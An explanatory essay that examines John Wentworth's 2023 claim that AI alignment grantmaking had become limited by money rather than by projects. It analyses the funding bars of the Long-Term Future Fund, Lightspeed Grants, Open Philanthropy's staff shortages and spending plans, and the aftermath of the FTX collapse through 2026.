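# John Wentworth's 2023 claim that alignment grantmaking was limited by funding

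## What did Wentworth claim in July 2023, and what had changed?

AI alignment is the research field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. In the early 2020s, a handful of philanthropic funders paid for most of the alignment work done outside the AI companies, and for years their staff reported that they had more money than good projects to spend it on. In July 2023 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, published a short note called *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. He claimed that grantmakers, who decide which projects receive charitable money, now had more good projects than they could fund.

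### The funders

Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023, later updated) describes all five funders that matter here. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and about 12% of what it has given away went to AI safety. Its median AI safety grant is about $257,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relies mainly on the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, was the second largest, with a median grant of $100,000.

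The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) works on a smaller scale. It collects donations and makes grants, many of them to individuals, with a median size of $25,000. About 40% of its income in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy. Lightspeed Grants was a fast grant round that Lightcone Infrastructure ran in 2023 with $5 million, again mostly from Tallinn. The FTX Future Fund no longer existed by then. It had opened in February 2022 as part of a foundation that, according to the fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), got its money primarily from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Several of these funders treated AI safety as one part of longtermist funding, which aims to improve the far future and also supports work on pandemics and nuclear war.

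A funder is funding-limited when it can't afford all the projects it judges worth funding. Suppose a small fund has $300,000 and receives six applications for $100,000 each. If it judges four of them worth funding, it can pay for only three, so a donor who gives another $100,000 makes the fourth possible. If it judges only two worth funding, it has $100,000 left over, and the donor's money would also go unspent.

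A fund's funding bar is the lowest quality of application it will still pay for. The bar rises if the fund loses $100,000 or if two excellent new applicants turn up. A rejected applicant can't tell which happened, and much of the argument under Wentworth's post was about whether the bar had risen because there was less money or because there were more strong applicants.

### The overhang

For years, funders in the field had had money left unspent, which Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, called a funding overhang. Most of these funders had ties to effective altruism, the movement for doing as much good as possible with money and careers. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd tried to measure the movement's overhang. He estimated that donors had committed roughly $46 billion, including $22.5 billion from Moskovitz and $16.5 billion from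 the founders of FTX, and were giving away about $420 million a year, or about 1% of the total. He also estimated that since 2015 committed capital had grown about 37% a year, annual giving about 21%, and the number of engaged people about 14%.

A commenter under Wentworth's post quoted those three rates to explain where the surplus had come from. Todd had warned that he estimated most of the figures off the top of his head. The 14% is growth in 2020 alone, and he thought the community had grown faster between 2015 and 2017. The figures cover malaria prevention and animal welfare as well as AI, although he had the impression that longtermist money had grown faster than money for global health.

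Todd illustrated the overhang with an example. If donors had $10 billion in 2015 and could spend 2% of it every year without running it down, they could spend $200 million a year. Employing 30% of a community of 2,500 people at $100,000 each would cost $75 million, leaving $125 million a year with no obvious use. With $50 billion and 7,500 people in 2021, donors could spend $1 billion a year, wages would cost $225 million, and $775 million would be left over. Todd concluded that a good grantmaker, research leader or founder was typically worth more to the community than a new donor giving $3 million a year. He also wrote that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value, and that a crash in technology shares and cryptocurrencies would make money scarcer relative to people.

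### What the post claimed

In July 2023, Wentworth wrote that for the previous few years alignment grantmakers had mostly told him they lacked projects and people, not money. They had some money left after funding whatever they found promising, so the hard problem was using it to recruit or train new researchers. He then wrote, "Within the past month or two, that situation has reversed."

Wentworth offered two pieces of evidence, both hearsay. He had heard that Lightspeed Grants had received far more applications of basic promise than it could fund, and that the LTFF no longer had enough money for all the grants it wanted to make. He disclosed that the LTFF was funding his own work at the time, which gave him some reason to be well informed and also some stake in the fund's finances. He said he was not a grantmaker and was only passing on casual conversation, and he asked people who knew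 more to comment.

Wentworth did not claim to know whether the shortage would last. Alignment research had gone mainstream, and he expected this to bring in both researchers and funders. The researchers might have arrived faster, in which case the money would catch up, or the shortage might be the new normal. He concluded that donors who had held back because the field had enough money should give now, and that earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income) might become useful again if the shortage lasted. He also thought that grants for recruitment and for training junior people made much less sense for the time being, and that applicants might improve their chances by asking for less.

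Wentworth wrote about alignment grantmaking as a whole. His post did not mention FTX or single out independent researchers, people like himself who work on a personal grant or savings. Commenters made the link to FTX, and one commenter argued that individuals and small projects were shorter of money than organisations.

### The FTX explanation

One commenter gave the fullest explanation, dating the shortage from the fall of FTX. The commenter said FTX had a lot of money and a low bar for funding, so more projects started and even more people felt encouraged to join the field. Some of the projects were poor, but others were good ones whose founders had lacked connections or wrote bad proposals. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, promised grants never arrived, and some organisations were afraid to spend what they had already received in case the bankruptcy administrators clawed it back.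 Other funders covered part of the gap. When new grant rounds opened some months later, applications overwhelmed them. The commenter attributed this mainly to the growth FTX had set off, and partly to organisations replacing lost grants and the field's normal growth.

Estimates of the money at stake vary with what they count. According to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022), the Future Fund planned at its launch to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and said it had awarded $160 million by 1 September 2022. In October the wider FTX Foundation said it had given $140 million, $90 million of it through the Future Fund, but the Khaleej Times noted that nobody could say how much had reached recipients and how much was due in later instalments. *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (Gamboa, 2022) gives a total of $190 million for the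 foundation and related nonprofits. The gap between the $160 million awarded and the $90 million given is probably mostly money that had been promised but not yet paid.

Forbes valued Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion in mid-2022, about half of all the wealth that Sempere (2022) counted as allocated to effective altruism at its peak. But he had set up no endowment to back those promises because, as he told an interviewer in October, his wealth was not liquid enough. When the Future Fund's leaders resigned in November, they said it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

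AI received a modest part of the total. The FTX Future Fund (2022) reported making 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million up to mid-June, of which 76, worth $20 million, were for AI. Counting up to August, McAleese arrived at about $32 million for AI safety. A commenter on Wentworth's post put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety for all of 2022 at over $70 million and the LTFF's at about $5 million. In roughly half a year, a new fund had committed nearly half as much to AI safety as the field's largest funder spent in twelve months. Losing it was a serious blow, even without counting the larger sums that people had expected to follow.

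The "low bar" description fits the Future Fund's regranting programme but not its open call. The open call attracted more than 1,700 applications across all its areas and funded 69, about 4%. The regranting programme gave more than 100 outsiders budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. The fund's staff screened their choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. Of the 76 AI grants, 60 came through this programme.

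Many of the small regrants went to newcomers. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer research, mostly in AI safety, and up to $490,000 went to a nine-week summer course in machine learning safety for up to 100 students. In *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023), Vilhelm Skoglund and a co-author cite an estimate that the technical side of the field had only about 300 full-time researchers in September 2022. If even a fraction of the hundred or so students stayed, they would be a noticeable addition. The open call did less to widen the field. The fund had hoped to attract founders from outside and was disappointed, because most of the applications it liked came from people who already worked in its areas or belonged to the effective altruism community.

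### Rival causes

The field was growing well before Bankman-Fried gave it any money. Skoglund and his co-author cite a figure of about 20 full-time technical researchers at the end of 2016, and going from 20 to 300 in under six years means growth of around 60% a year. A commenter on Wentworth's post used lower recent rates, 30% a year for researchers and 15% for organisations, and estimated that total funding had been flat for two years. Even at that rate, the number of researchers would grow by about 70% over two years of flat funding. A surplus would eventually have disappeared without any bankruptcy. Skoglund and his co-author add that funders had also become more certain about what was worth funding, so more projects would qualify even with no new applicants. However, steady growth doesn't explain well why the situation would reverse within a month or two.

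Tech layoffs and OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 fit Wentworth's date much better. One commenter had left the driverless-car company Waymo that March, after layoffs and a hiring freeze increased the workload, and moved into interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Another had left Amazon after layoffs there and said GPT-4 had made safety work seem more urgent. A third returned from a London conference astonished at how many skilled people were switching to interpretability from other fields. Someone who changed course in March could easily have been applying for grants by early summer. But the evidence is only two personal accounts and one person's impression, and nobody in the thread counted how many applicants had switched for these reasons.

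There is better evidence for the fall in share and cryptocurrency prices, and it begins before the collapse of FTX. According to a commenter, Todd had already reported in August 2022 that committed capital was down by half. That summer he also wrote an essay called "Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'", which *Monthly Overload of EA* (2022) listed with a reply from Owen Cotton-Barratt defending his own use of the term. A month earlier the charity evaluator GiveWell (2022), which directs money to global health, had announced a reversal very like the one Wentworth would describe. In six months it had gone from having more money than it could spend well to having too little. GPT-4 cannot have contributed to this, and FTX still appeared solvent. GiveWell did attribute part of the change to its own success in finding things to fund.

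Falling share prices do not explain the funding shortage in the summer of 2023, however. By then the shares of Meta, Facebook's parent company and an important source of Moskovitz's wealth, had regained much of what they had lost. Even if the $50 billion in Todd's illustration were halved, the remaining $25 billion would yield $500 million a year, against a wage bill of $225 million. By that arithmetic, donors would still be rich enough to employ everyone, so a shortage at the funds that make the grants must come from how fast the money is released, and to whom.

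When Open Philanthropy announced that its bar for funding would have to rise, it cited several causes: a larger number of funding opportunities, the fall in Meta's shares, its own rising rate of spending and the growth of the longtermist community (Karnofsky, 2023, *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*). A combination of causes seems closer to the truth than any single one. The loss of FTX stands out because it took away money and left the applicants still looking for funding. Still, the commenter's view that FTX-induced growth was the main reason for the crowded rounds of 2023 goes further than the evidence. We cannot separate the applicants whom the Future Fund encouraged from those who became interested after using GPT-4.

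### When the shortage began

Some commenters also thought Wentworth had the date wrong. One said money had been short ever since FTX collapsed, and another said the shortage had lasted at least several months. The earlier date fits the loss of money better. Open Philanthropy temporarily stopped making most longtermist grants in November 2022, as it explained in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022), and nobody working at a funder that winter can have thought money was plentiful. But the excess of applicants only became visible after new rounds had opened and closed, and Wentworth relied on what grantmakers told him afterwards. His "month or two" is probably more accurate for when the news got out than for when the shortage began.

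The LTFF is a partial exception, because its finances did change in 2023. Open Philanthropy was moving from funding it directly to matching other donors' gifts, as the two tried to become more independent of each other. Skoglund and his co-author give this as part of the reason for the gap in the LTFF's budget that autumn.

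## Did the small funders have more good applications than money?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is the easier of Wentworth's two examples to check, because its managers score applications and adjust the score needed for approval as the fund's available money changes. Two of them, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, explained the method in August 2023 in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*. One manager leads the review of each application, weighs its benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may add their own scores. The fund approves the application if the average exceeds a threshold, which was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 when Zhang and Parikh wrote.

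From March 2022 to March 2023 the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. The applications that scored between the old threshold and the new one are better evidence of a shortage of money than the rejection rate of about 70%. The managers would have funded those applications a year earlier, whereas even a fund with unlimited money would reject projects it thought useless or harmful.

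### What the higher bar cut off

Zhang and Parikh illustrated these applications with invented grants. Parikh ranked six months of real applications by score and added up their costs from the top to see which ones a given budget would cover. The two then drew applications at random from each budget band, and Zhang altered and blended them to protect the applicants. Each row below shows projects that the fund would add if it raised that row's amount over six months.

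| Raised in six months | Corresponding bar | Examples of added projects |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | above 2.9 | A year for a machine learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability ($120,000); four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000); two weeks for a legal researcher to study how antitrust law affects cooperation on AI safety ($2,500) |
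| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD, whose earlier grant had produced little, to try a different research area ($85,000); extra human evaluations for a study of ways to fine-tune language models ($11,000) |

The rise to 2.5 cut off the projects in the bottom row, and the rise to 2.9 cut off some of those in the middle. The second loss looks more serious, because a growing field wants to keep promising graduates who have senior collaborators, whereas few donors would regret losing a second grant to someone whose first had led nowhere. Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant as a recent graduate of an elite university, with some experience but nothing exceptional, who wants six to twelve months of funding for a project that a mentor likes and the managers don't. Most such applications would have just passed at 2.0 and just failed at 2.5.

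The scores are rough because managers score carefully only near the threshold, and mainly try to judge whether an application will clear it. A difference of 0.4 therefore doesn't correspond to any measured amount of good. But the ranking shows what the managers would fund next if they had more money, which is enough to tell whether the fund is funding-limited by its own standards.

Less money and better applications both raised the LTFF's funding bar. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) attributes the first rise to a fall in the total money available for longtermist projects, and the later ones to a lack of cash at the LTFF itself. At the old bar of 2.0, the fund could have spent $7.5 million in six months of 2023, more than it had spent in any six months before November 2022. Zhang and Parikh attributed this to an increase in both the number and the quality of applications.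 But the counts show little growth in number during 2023, with 878 applications in the year to March 2023 (about 73 a month) and 825 in the eleven months from May 2023 (75 a month). Unless applications were counted differently in the two periods, most of the growth in number came earlier.

### The gap in August 2023

Until 2023 the LTFF shared staff as well as money with Open Philanthropy. Its chair, Asya Bergal, also worked at Open Philanthropy, and so did the board member who advised EA Funds, the organisation that runs the LTFF. In August 2023 EA Funds announced that Bergal would step down as chair, and that under the new match Open Philanthropy would add $2 to every $1 from other donors for six months, up to $3.5 million.

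The match wasn't obviously a cut in Open Philanthropy's support, which had been about $3 million in 2022, or 40% of the $7.4 million the LTFF took in that year. But now the fund would get the money only if other people gave first, and their donations had dropped to about $120,000 a month. One commenter suspected that the match was a parting gift to a fund that no longer met Open Philanthropy's standards. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote that donors shouldn't necessarily take the match as a strong endorsement. She said it was meant to amplify the judgement of people outside Open Philanthropy who had looked at the fund and liked it.

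At the end of the month, Zhang and Parikh published an appeal for donations, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, under their forum names (Linch and calebp, 2023). They estimated that the LTFF could give away $1 million a month at the 2.5 bar. Six months of grants plus $200,000 for running costs came to $6.2 million. They expected about $700,000 in donations without a special effort, which the match would turn into $2.1 million, leaving a shortfall of $4.1 million.

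Donors needed to give $2 million beyond the $700,000 that the fund already expected to close the gap, because Open Philanthropy's match was limited to $3.5 million. The expected $700,000 would use up $1.4 million of the match. The remaining $2.1 million would match only the next $1.05 million of donations, bringing in $3.15 million altogether, and donors would have to provide the last $950,000 without a match. With an unlimited match, they could have closed the gap by giving a third of it, or just under $1.4 million. Earlier that month EA Funds had given a lower figure of $1.27 million, which is only right if the match has no limit.

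The size of the gap depends heavily on the target of $1 million a month. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that the fund had recommended $13 million in grants over the previous sixteen months, or about $800,000 a month. The target was therefore nearly a quarter above the fund's usual pace, and it assumed a stricter bar than the fund had used for most of that period. Even at its old pace, the fund would have needed about $4.9 million for six months of grants and would have been $2.8 million short.

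One commenter objected that the fund did not seem short of money, since its public statistics showed about $2 million in the bank. A fund manager replied that the balance was $1.8 million, that part of it was already promised to grantees, and that the fund was giving out more each month than it received, even after raising its bar for grants twice. The reply is convincing, because Zhang and Parikh estimate that reserves and firm pledges would together cover only about $1 million of new grants, which the fund would have spent in five or six weeks at its old pace.

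The fund had got into this position partly by choice. In 2022 it took in $7.4 million and paid out about $12 million by one of its own counts, or closer to $9 million if the sixteen-month total in its payout report is spread evenly. The LTFF's policy is not to save from one year to the next. When donations are high, it lowers its bar and looks for more applicants, and when they are low, it raises the bar or sends applicants elsewhere. Its managers argued that donors dislike idle money and can invest it better themselves. A fund with this policy will run short sooner than one that saves, so the jump from 2.0 to 2.9 probably exaggerates how much scarcer money had become in the field as a whole.

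### Whether the LTFF was short of managers

A commenter under *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* suggested that funders might be limited by evaluation capacity, the staff time for deciding on grants, and pointed out that the LTFF's managers worked part-time. The fund did have too few managers. It had about five at any one time, and most of them spent most of their working hours on other jobs. Parikh was the only full-time employee of EA Funds, which also ran three other funds. Grantmakers could claim $60 an hour, though many worked for free.

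The median applicant waited about four weeks for an answer, and some waited far longer. In the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one person said they had applied at the end of April, emailed twice over four months and heard nothing. The fund apologised for missing the emails. Rejected applicants generally got no feedback. The fund had no technical expert in biosecurity, and EA Funds had found it hard to hire managers because few people had grantmaking experience and the good candidates had other valuable work to do.

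In the summer of 2023, the LTFF was short of both money and evaluation capacity, but the shortage of money determined how many grants it made. In August, its reserves were falling, and managers were refusing applications they had already read and scored above the previous bar. If evaluation capacity had been the tighter limit, money should have piled up while applications waited. More managers would have given applicants faster answers and perhaps found better projects, but the fund couldn't have paid for those projects.

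Much of the evidence for this comes from people who were asking for donations, so they had a reason to describe the rejected projects favourably. Some of them were fairly candid, though. Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager who also ran Lightcone, thought the next $1.3 million would fund some of the best grants he had seen at the fund, but was unsure how valuable anything beyond about $2 million would be. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, wanted to fund between a third and a half of the AI safety applications he had reviewed and thought the fund could use another $2 million to $3 million. Both figures are below the official shortfall of $4.1 million.

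Habryka attributed part of the demand to SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, because its participants were now applying for money to continue their work. The LTFF had given the programme $316,000, so it had helped to train some of the people it could no longer afford to support.

The fund's payout reports are better evidence than its appeals, because they count grants it had made. Bergal and colleagues reported an acceptance rate of 37.4% for January 2022 to April 2023. For the next eleven months, Zhang and colleagues reported 19.3%, or 159 of 825 applications. Recommended grants fell from about $800,000 a month to about $570,000. Since applications were arriving at much the same rate, a surge of weak ones can't easily explain why the acceptance rate fell by almost half.

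### After the appeal

Donors responded quickly. Linch (2023) reported on 13 September that the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. He considered the fund "no longer very funding constrained" for the next six months, though he still wanted more money for it. The fund could now spend about $550,000 a month, roughly half of its target. That was enough to cover everything in the $1 million tier and about half of the projects in the $5 million tier. The emergency ended perhaps two months after Wentworth's post, but the fund was still turning down projects it would have supported that spring.

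By 21 December donors had used up the whole match. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the bar had peaked around September and had returned to its early 2023 level by the following spring. In November 2023 the managers had described, again in fictional form, some applications they had narrowly rejected for lack of money. One came from a software engineer with seven years' experience who wanted $50,000 to spend six months moving into AI safety. Another was a $25,000 request to continue alignment and interpretability research on a language model that plays chess. Once the bar fell, Zhang and colleagues told donors to treat the same list as examples of what the fund would now narrowly accept.

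Money still wasn't plentiful after the recovery. In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published another fictionalised list of grants at or just below its bar. It included $60,000 for a published machine learning researcher to study deception in language models for six months, and $175,000 for three years of doctoral work on predicting the behaviour of AI systems. One reader complained that the list didn't show which projects had passed. On paper these applicants look at least as strong as many in the middle row of the 2023 table, although invented summaries written more than a year apart are hard to compare.

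The LTFF still had about $3.7 million when EA Funds announced its closure in August 2026, enough for more than six months of grants at the pace of 2023 and early 2024. Parikh wrote that the managers had found other work they considered more valuable, and that many other funders had entered the field since 2017. Some of his favourite grants, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, had also caused legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund. About a quarter of the remaining money went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds set up with full-time staff. Most of the rest was to go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that grew out of Lightspeed Grants.

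### Lightspeed Grants

Lightspeed had no fixed threshold like the LTFF's. Its evaluators stated how much value each project would create at different levels of funding, and its funders decided how much money to entrust to each evaluator. An algorithm then used both to produce a list of grants. Each evaluator's money could therefore run out at a different level of project quality.

An applicant rejected by Lightspeed posted figures from the rejection email under Wentworth's post. About 600 applicants had asked for a total of $150 million by default and $350 million at most, and the original budget was $5 million. The budget was therefore about 3% of the default amount requested. The applicant took this to mean that Lightspeed could fund only about 3% of applications, but the two percentages would match only if successful applicants had asked for as much on average as everyone else and received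 all of it. Lightspeed accepted requests from $5,000 to $5 million, so the budget could have covered a single grant or a hundred stipends of $50,000.

The acceptance rate turned out to be much higher than 3%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of recipients (2023) shows 95 Lightspeed grants, about 16% of the number of applicants. The grants averaged about $100,000, while the average request was $250,000.

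None of this shows how many of the 600 applications were good. One commenter used a model to estimate that high-quality requests totaled only $2 million to $3 million, which would have left Lightspeed with money to spare. But the model's range ran from $25,000 to $25 million, so it is compatible with almost any view of the round, including Wentworth's.

An evaluator who had read the applications gave a much higher figure. He found $15 million to $20 million of grants that met the standard he had used in earlier rounds at other funds, and guessed that he could have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. By his standard, good requests came to three or four times the budget, but only 10% to 13% of the money requested. This is one person's judgement, and the organisers were looking for more donors, but it is much better informed than the commenter's model.

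More money arrived before the round ended, which provides a further test. The first set of grants came to about $5.7 million and went to 68 recipients. Lightspeed then reversed some of its rejections and brought the total to $9.62 million. The second set included 27 recipients who had got nothing in the first, although three of those had already received larger emergency grants from a related programme. The evaluators evidently still had projects they wanted to fund after the original budget ran out. But the recipients also included a vegan nutrition project and the events team of the Centre for Effective Altruism, so the total overstates what alignment research received.

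Lightspeed's unmet demand also can't simply be added to the LTFF's, because people could apply to several funders for the same project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which ran a round at the same time, reported that its applicant pool was similar to Lightspeed's. The LTFF itself received about $198,000 from Lightspeed and $564,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own round, so some of the money that eased the LTFF's shortage came from another fund that was short of money.

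Lightcone never repeated the Lightspeed round, and Habryka later said funding was one of the main obstacles. Lightspeed had paid five evaluators $20,000 each and taken about eight months of staff time. He thought Lightcone would need roughly $500,000 a year to keep running such rounds. Open Philanthropy had told Lightcone it would support only the work on LessWrong, and FTX was suing Lightcone. In this case the lack of evaluation capacity was itself a funding problem, because nobody was paying for the people and systems needed to give out grants.

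Lightcone Commons, which Lightcone announced in July 2026, covers these costs by charging funders 3% for the platform and 2% for the evaluators, with discounts for large donors. EA Funds expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, from funders including Tallinn and Moskovitz. Before discounts, the platform fee on that would be $450,000 to $750,000, about as much as Habryka had said he needed for a year. Lightcone Commons had decided the first round of grants by November 2026.

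## Was Open Philanthropy short of money or of people to give it away?

Open Philanthropy spent about fourteen times as much on AI safety in 2022 as the LTFF did, so the LTFF could run out of money while the field still had plenty. One commenter under Wentworth's post had asked Open Philanthropy staff about this at an effective altruism conference, and the staff said they had too few qualified AI safety grantmakers to hand out the money fast enough. If the staff were right, giving the field's largest funder more money would have changed little.

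### Large grants and familiar applicants

Another commenter supported this explanation with figures for the two funders' AI safety grants in 2022.

| | Open Philanthropy | LTFF |
|---|---|---|
| Number of grants | 53 | 135 |
| Total | over $70 million | about $5 million |
| Average grant | about $1.3 million | about $38,000 |
| Median grant | $239,000 | $19,000 |

The commenter argued that a grant takes a similar amount of administrative work whatever its size, so a funder with too few staff will favour large grants. Suppose a grantmaker has 1,500 hours a year for evaluations and each takes 20 hours, which is enough time for 75 grants. At the median sizes in the table, those grants would total about $18 million at Open Philanthropy and $1.4 million at the LTFF. The commenter thought that Redwood Research, an established AI safety organisation, might find it easier to get $1 million than an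 individual would to get $10,000.

The table doesn't show that staff time was the limit, though. Two funders with plenty of staff would produce the same figures if one specialised in organisations and the other in individuals. And the LTFF, which made more grants with part-time managers, ran out of money first.

A third commenter had talked to some grantmakers and thought the real divide was between applicants they knew and applicants they didn't. The person who had made the comparison agreed, but thought organisations were more likely to be well known because they publish more research, market themselves and hold events. Someone else objected that this reversed cause and effect, because a founder needs money before there is an organisation, and people whom grantmakers already know are more likely to start one. People they don't know as well, the objector argued, have a better chance of getting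 anything if they ask for a small grant as independent researchers.

### Ajeya Cotra's account

In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra, the senior program officer for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, responded publicly to talk of tight funding. She wrote that AI safety was a top priority and that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on it. But she said its teams for AI governance, technical safety and capacity building (which supports people entering the field) were all "quite understaffed" and couldn't evaluate every plausible grant.

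The shortage was worst in her own area. She was the only person who worked mainly on technical research grants, and she had no team. One colleague was due to join in October, and she expected building much more capacity to take several months.

Cotra had started making grants in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed. She spent her first few months working full-time on applicants who had lost FTX funding, most of them academics. Since then she had spent much of her time renewing existing grants and looking at projects referred by Open Philanthropy's advisers. She had held off on open calls because she couldn't have kept up with the applications. The capacity-building team did run open calls, but its AI safety grants mostly helped people gain skills. A technical researcher whom none of the advisers knew therefore had no obvious way to get a grant, which fits the view that familiarity mattered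 most.

The advantage that the commenter saw in being an organisation applied only to established ones. Cotra set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's doctorate or change of career, because new organisations often led to complications, particularly when their founders were young and inexperienced. Senior staff hadn't had time to agree on a policy for such grants, so they had to think each one through from scratch, which took still more of their time.

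A reader was surprised that so few people made grants at a funder that had given over $300 million to reduce AI risk, and asked whether anyone had done Cotra's job full-time before November 2022. The only predecessor anyone named was Daniel Dewey, who had left by May 2021.

In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023), Asya Bergal, who worked for both funders, estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. She warned against concluding that a project was poor value just because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it.

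Oliver Habryka doubted that applying would have helped them. He expected Open Philanthropy to keep most of them waiting for months or send them back to the LTFF. He guessed that its capacity-building team made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff, while the LTFF made about 250 with the equivalent of one and a half. Earlier in the discussion he had put the Open Philanthropy team's figure at 50 to 100, so his estimate is very rough. Still, 250 more grants would have been a heavy load for a team of that size.

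But the LTFF had already evaluated these projects. Open Philanthropy could have paid for them with one large grant to the fund, as Habryka pointed out, using very little of its own staff time. Instead it offered a capped match, and Caleb Parikh had the impression that it didn't want to commit to evaluating good applications that the LTFF couldn't afford. The lack of staff explains why Open Philanthropy didn't examine these applicants itself, but not why it let a fund that had examined them run short of money.

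### The higher bar

Another commenter under Wentworth's post argued that Open Philanthropy had behaved like a funder short of money by raising its funding bar after FTX collapsed. At the end of January 2023, Karnofsky explained how Open Philanthropy had chosen the new bar.

Team leaders first ranked nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX funders. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They ranked parts of some grants separately, since a grant's first $1 million might do much more good than its second.

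The staff then worked out how much they could spend each year if they wanted to use up the capital available for longtermist grants in 20 to 50 years. At a real return of 5%, spending about 8% of the initial capital each year exhausts it in 20 years, and spending 5.5% exhausts it in 50. They assumed longtermist work would get 30% to 50% of Open Philanthropy's money.

Finally they divided the ranking into tiers and looked at the cost of funding everything down to each tier. With "a heavy dose of intuition", they decided to fund the top four tiers, and to fund the fifth only under certain conditions. One condition was that the grant shouldn't take much time to investigate, so the shortage of staff affected the funding bar.

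About 40% of the money granted in the previous 18 months had gone to grants in the top four tiers, and about 70% to grants in the top five. Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable estimate of the share that would still qualify. These are shares of money, so they are a poor guide to how many applicants would now fail. A commenter found 142 longtermist grants worth about $235 million in the public database for roughly the same period. The ten largest accounted for more than half of the money, so Open Philanthropy could have refused dozens of small grants without changing the percentages much.

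Karnofsky still expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects now had no other funder. If spending roughly doubled, it would use up the capital in about 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore had the money to fund more projects in 2023, but preferred to keep it for later ones.

Several commenters thought Open Philanthropy was spending too slowly. One wrote that it made no sense to arrange 50 years of funding for alignment research if human-level AI would arrive in 20. Karnofsky replied that extra money could be especially useful shortly before such AI arrived, when the strategic picture would be clearer, and that even a 10% to 25% chance of a later arrival was some reason to save. After looking through the ranking, he thought the projects below the funding bar weren't strong enough to justify spending faster. Outsiders couldn't check this without seeing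 the ranking. The heads of several organisations offered to let Open Philanthropy publish their organisations' tiers, but one later withdrew the offer for fear that people would misread them.

### Three limits on spending

Good projects can go unfunded because a funder has no cash, because its long-run spending plan sets a funding bar they don't meet, or because its staff have no time to investigate them. All three can happen in the same field at once.

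Suppose a foundation has $1 billion and plans to spend it over 50 years, which allows about $55 million a year. It receives 80 promising applications for $1 million each. Its staff can rank them after a quick reading, and the year's budget covers the best 55. But each grant also needs a full investigation, and the foundation's four grantmakers can each complete ten a year. The foundation makes 40 grants, rejects 25 projects because they don't fit in the budget, and leaves 15 waiting because it doesn't have the staff to investigate them. Meanwhile, a small fund with $1 million has approved 30 grants of $50,000 and can pay for only 20.

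A donor who gives the small fund $500,000 immediately pays for the other ten grants. The same gift to the foundation funds no additional projects that year. Even another $200 million would only raise its annual budget by $11 million and lengthen the queue from 15 projects to 26. Hiring one more grantmaker would get ten more projects funded. If it hired two, its staff could investigate 60 projects, more than the original plan can fund, and it would then need more capital or faster spending to make further grants.

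A commenter under *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* pointed out that a new funder with its own staff would add both money and the capacity to evaluate grants. Open Philanthropy could also work around its shortage of staff by giving the small fund $500,000 and trusting its judgement.

Open Philanthropy's position in 2023 was much like the foundation's, at least in technical AI safety. It wasn't short of money, but its plan determined how good a project had to be to get funded, and it had too few staff to consider some plausible projects at all. Applicants could easily mistake either limit for a lack of money, because in both cases they didn't get a grant.

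### Spending since 2023

If staff time was limiting Open Philanthropy's AI spending, hiring should have increased that spending without any new donor. In autumn 2023 the organisation advertised 16 jobs in its catastrophic-risk teams. Yet its technical AI safety grants came to only $46 million in 2024, according to its chief executive, Alexander Berger, in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). They rose to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, after a detailed open call for technical research and a change to the approval process. A lack of wealth can't easily explain the low 2024 figure, because Meta's shares had already regained much of their value by summer 2023.

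Besides being short of staff time, Open Philanthropy apparently saw too few research directions that it wanted to fund on a large scale before 2025. Berger wrote that by early 2025 more capable AI had made experimental safety research more practical, and that progress now depended on funding and talent rather than on finding useful research paradigms.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Cotra left the same year. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), Coefficient Giving reported that it had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety giving in 2025 at over $400 million, probably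 because it counts more kinds of work. The growth was faster than the organisation had foreseen, as Berger had warned in March 2026 that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

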